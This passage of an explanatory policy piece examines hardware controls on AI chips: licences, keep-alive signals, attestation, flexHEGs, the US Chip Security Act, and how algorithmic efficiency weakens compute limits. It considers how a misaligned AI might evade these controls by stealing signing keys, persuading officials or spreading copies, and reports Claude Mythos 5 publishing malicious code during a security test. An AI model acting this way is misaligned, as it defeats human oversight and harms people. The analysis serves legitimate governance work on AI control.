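A location check can reveal that a chip is in the wrong place, but cannot switch it off. To make that possible, CNAS proposes an operating licence that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically. A dedicated security module in the chip would stop it from working without a current licence. Some companies already use such hardware licences for commercial purposes.

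RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024) studied a version called offline licensing, which does not need a permanent connection to the regulator. The regulator issues a signed file that allows one named chip a set amount of computing. The chip checks that the signature is valid and the file is unused, then counts down the remaining operations as it works. A licence for 10^21 operations would keep the chip from the earlier example running for about a month. The chip must keep its count through a power cut and refuse to load older versions of its built-in software. Otherwise, the owner could reset the count or bring back an old security hole.

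Mark Nitzberg's keep-alive signal is a very short-term licence. He told Hall that each data-centre chip would have to receive a message from the authorities every minute, and that the system would stop if the message didn't arrive. Unlike an ordinary kill switch, this would still work if an AI system cut its operators off from the machines, because cutting the connection would also stop the chips.

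The length of a licence determines how long a dangerous system could keep running after a regulator stops renewing it. With monthly licences, that might be another four weeks. A daily licence would be safer, but an incident like the break-ins during Anthropic's security tests could be over before it expired. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, the system would stop almost at once, but so would a hospital's software whenever the connection failed for more than a minute. Sending that signal to a million chips would also take 1.44 billion messages a day.

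Withholding a keep-alive signal could stop copies of an AI system that nobody can find, including copies of published weights, as long as they run on chips that need the signal. But unless each licence covers only particular software, this would stop everything else on those chips too. To stop a system that had spread to unknown machines, the authorities might have to switch off a large share of the world's AI chips. This would be less destructive than the global measures that Vermeer examined, but it would still do great damage.

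Attackers may also disable the part of the chip that checks the licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks through a chip, each of which would block essential functions unless it found current authorisation. An attacker would then have to defeat a very large number of blocks instead of one. Tampering with them would probably be harder for a misaligned AI system than for a smuggler, because the system could not physically handle the chip itself. Its best options might be to steal the key that signs the licences or persuade an official to renew them.

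### Reports of what a chip runs, and boxes that show tampering

A method called remote attestation also lets chips provide evidence of what software they are running. When a machine starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software, a short number that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the software. It signs the fingerprint and sends it to an outside verifier, who compares it with a list of approved programs. CNAS reports that Google already uses on-chip mechanisms to check remotely that chips in its data centres have not been compromised.

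CNAS suggests that AI developers could use similar methods to prove how much computing power and which data a training run used, without handing over the data. Two countries that distrusted each other might then be able to verify an agreement on the size of training runs. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that enforceable limits would make countries more confident that others were complying, and so give them more reason to cooperate.

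Counting operations on each chip is not enough, because a developer could divide a large run among thousands of chips, each with a modest total. RAND's paper considered a "fixed set" to prevent this. Chips in a set could exchange data quickly with each other, but their links to outside chips would be too slow for ordinary large-scale training. A set of 256 of the hypothetical chips would need about 31 years to complete 10^26 operations. This protection would weaken if developers found ways to train well over slow connections.

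All of these mechanisms work only if the owner cannot alter the hardware. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker who possesses the chip. It suggests starting with firmware updates that give exported chips an early form of operating licence. The next step would be hardware on which tampering leaves permanent signs, which could be enough if inspectors visited occasionally. Later chips could be tamper-proof, which would reduce the need for inspections. In 2024 CNAS estimated that adequate hardware security would take leading companies 18 months to four years of work.

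The most ambitious designs are flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues introduce them in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), the first of three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which each powerful chip would sit in a tamper-proof box with a small supervisor processor that monitors every instruction and data transfer. The supervisor could count operations, restrict the size of datasets or require a licence. Officials could change the rules later without replacing the hardware, and breaking into the box would ideally make the chip permanently useless.

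Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider implementing flexHEGs by building the equipment into new chips, retrofitting it to existing ones, or changing only firmware or software. Retrofitting could come sooner, but a box added later has to protect connections that weren't designed for it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls flexHEGs conceptual, and recommends developing offline licensing and fixed sets in parallel rather than waiting for flexHEGs.

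| Mechanism | State of development | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory software | In use | Depends largely on the owner's cooperation |
| Timed location checks | Technically feasible, but not yet a general requirement | Stolen keys and chips that go offline |
| Remote attestation | In products, for ordinary security | Attackers with physical access |
| Operating licences | In some commercial products, but only proposed for AI safety | Theft of the signing key |
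| One-minute keep-alive signal | Proposal | Outages stop useful work |
| Thousands of off-switches in one chip | Proposal | Needs new chips |
| FlexHEG | Concept | Needs very strong protection against tampering |

### Nvidia's objection and other doubts

Nvidia rejected built-in switches in 2025 with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." (quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*). The company argued that hackers and hostile governments could exploit any deliberate way of disabling chips. This is a serious objection to a keep-alive signal. If many hospitals and power companies relied on chips that needed a signal from one authority to keep running, an attacker who blocked the signal could stop all those chips.

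Engineers could reduce the danger by using several servers and allowing a longer gap between messages, though the longer gap would also give a dangerous system more time. The objection is much weaker against location checks, which don't need to disable anything. CNAS also argues that on-chip controls don't require secret monitoring or back doors, because a chip's user can prove a specific fact about it without revealing anything else.

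Governments could abuse licences too. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of two models. If it also controlled the licences for American chips, it could cut off any model running on them, anywhere in the world. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests requiring several parties to authorise a chip's use. For example, five countries might each hold a key, with any three needed to renew a licence. No single country could then cut off the others, but three acting together still could. Any three could also keep a dangerous system running even if the other two objected.

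Buyers who distrust such controls have reason to look for chips without them. CNAS raised a similar concern that broad export restrictions would push American companies out of the supply chain. Chip control works best while there are no good alternatives, and heavy-handed use would encourage other countries to develop them.

Chips already sold are a further problem. A firmware update could add location checks and simple licences to some of them, but it could not add thousands of embedded switches. Suppose that the total computing power of new chips doubles each year and that every new chip has a control from now on. If no old chips wear out, those without the control would provide an eighth of all computing power after three years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would let people do more with those old chips.

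Imperfect controls can still be useful. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that location checks would help officials identify suspicious activity and direct their limited resources. If 500 chips in one shipment stopped responding to location checks on the same day, officials would know where to send an inspector. But early warning would help much less against a system that could do irreversible damage before the inspector arrived.

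### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring location checks, but not switches. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had included the Chip Security Act in its final version of the annual defence policy bill. Congress was on track to pass the bill within days. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment.

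The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies either track the location of advanced AI chips sent abroad or monitor inventories of them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, points out that under its text the bill cannot be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would disable a chip outside a permitted area. This limit on the bill answers much of Nvidia's objection, but it also means the law would help officials find a chip without giving them any way to disable it.

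Chip companies have disagreed about whether even tracking is practical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

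Nvidia moved some way towards tracking its chips in December 2025, when it announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the Senate that the company had deployed the tool to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. Faisal reports that Nvidia will require "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. But CSET found that inventory tools fall short on security, so a determined smuggler might still feed them false data.

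How much the law achieves will depend on its details. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) examines the version that a House committee passed in March, which gave the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and listed "periodic" inspections as one option. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that owners could move chips before an inspection they expected. A surprise inspection would need to check only a sample. If 5% of a large shipment is missing, an inspector who looks for 60 randomly chosen chips from it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one gone. With advance warning, the owner might be able to borrow enough chips to pass.

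### How a compute limit loses its force

Even if governments agreed to ban training runs above 10^26 operations and chips enforced the limit perfectly, it would weaken over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that this efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

Consider a dangerous capability that takes 10^27 operations to train today, ten times the limit. After *t* years it would take 10^27/6^*t* operations. This falls to 10^26 when 6^*t* = 10, so

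*t* = ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years.

The next table continues the calculation, again using chips that perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips needed to finish in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 290,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 48,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 220 |

The rate of efficiency improvement is uncertain and may change. The limit would hold for about 2.1 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, and for one year if it improved tenfold. Developers may also keep their best methods secret, so a group with smuggled chips could take longer than the table implies. Faster chips would further reduce the number needed.

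Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improved. They would have to divide it by six each year to keep the same capability out of reach. After four years it would apply to anyone with a couple of hundred chips, including many universities and ordinary businesses, and checking all of them would be much harder than watching a few enormous data centres.

A limit of 10^26 operations might already be too high. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He also said that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high. Outsiders therefore cannot reliably tell from a model's performance whether its developer obeyed a limit, which is an argument for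 having the chips report it.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with his figures, because researchers find better algorithms by running many experiments, most of them much smaller than a full training run. A company could do a thousand runs of 10^25 operations without exceeding a limit of 10^26 per run. A cap on a company's total computing power would restrict those experiments and might slow improvements in algorithms, but it would also restrict medical research, safety research and every other use of the chips.

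### Large training runs, mass deployment and small-scale misuse

Chip control is best suited to very large training runs. These need tens of thousands of fast chips working together for months, so there are many chances to notice them and few organisations to watch. Export controls, attestation and inspections could make a secret run of that size difficult. These controls could delay a dangerous capability, perhaps long enough for safety research to make progress, but better algorithms would eventually let smaller groups develop it.

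Mass deployment also requires a lot of hardware. If eight chips can run 100 agents at once, a million agents need 80,000 chips. A system trying to gain control by running enormous numbers of copies would therefore need so many chips that licences could restrict its access to them. This protection may last longer than a limit on training, because each additional copy running at the same time needs more computing power. It would weaken as developers reduced the computing power needed to run each copy.

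Chip controls mostly can't prevent small-scale misuse. A criminal who uses one agent for fraud or hacking may need only a single server, and a small model may run on a gaming computer. CNAS thinks on-chip controls should apply mainly to specialised data-centre chips, and that consumer chips should have limited controls only if governments begin to restrict their export. Extending strict licences to every personal computer would require far more surveillance and still miss the machines people already own.

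A licensed operator can also do harm with licensed chips. When Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code during a security test, it was working for a company that had the right to run it. The chips could have correctly reported that they were running an approved model, and the attack would still have gone ahead. Withholding a keep-alive signal could have stopped the model once somebody noticed, but Anthropic could have stopped it without that mechanism. Preventing such incidents depends on how developers train their models, what permissions they give them and how closely they monitor them.
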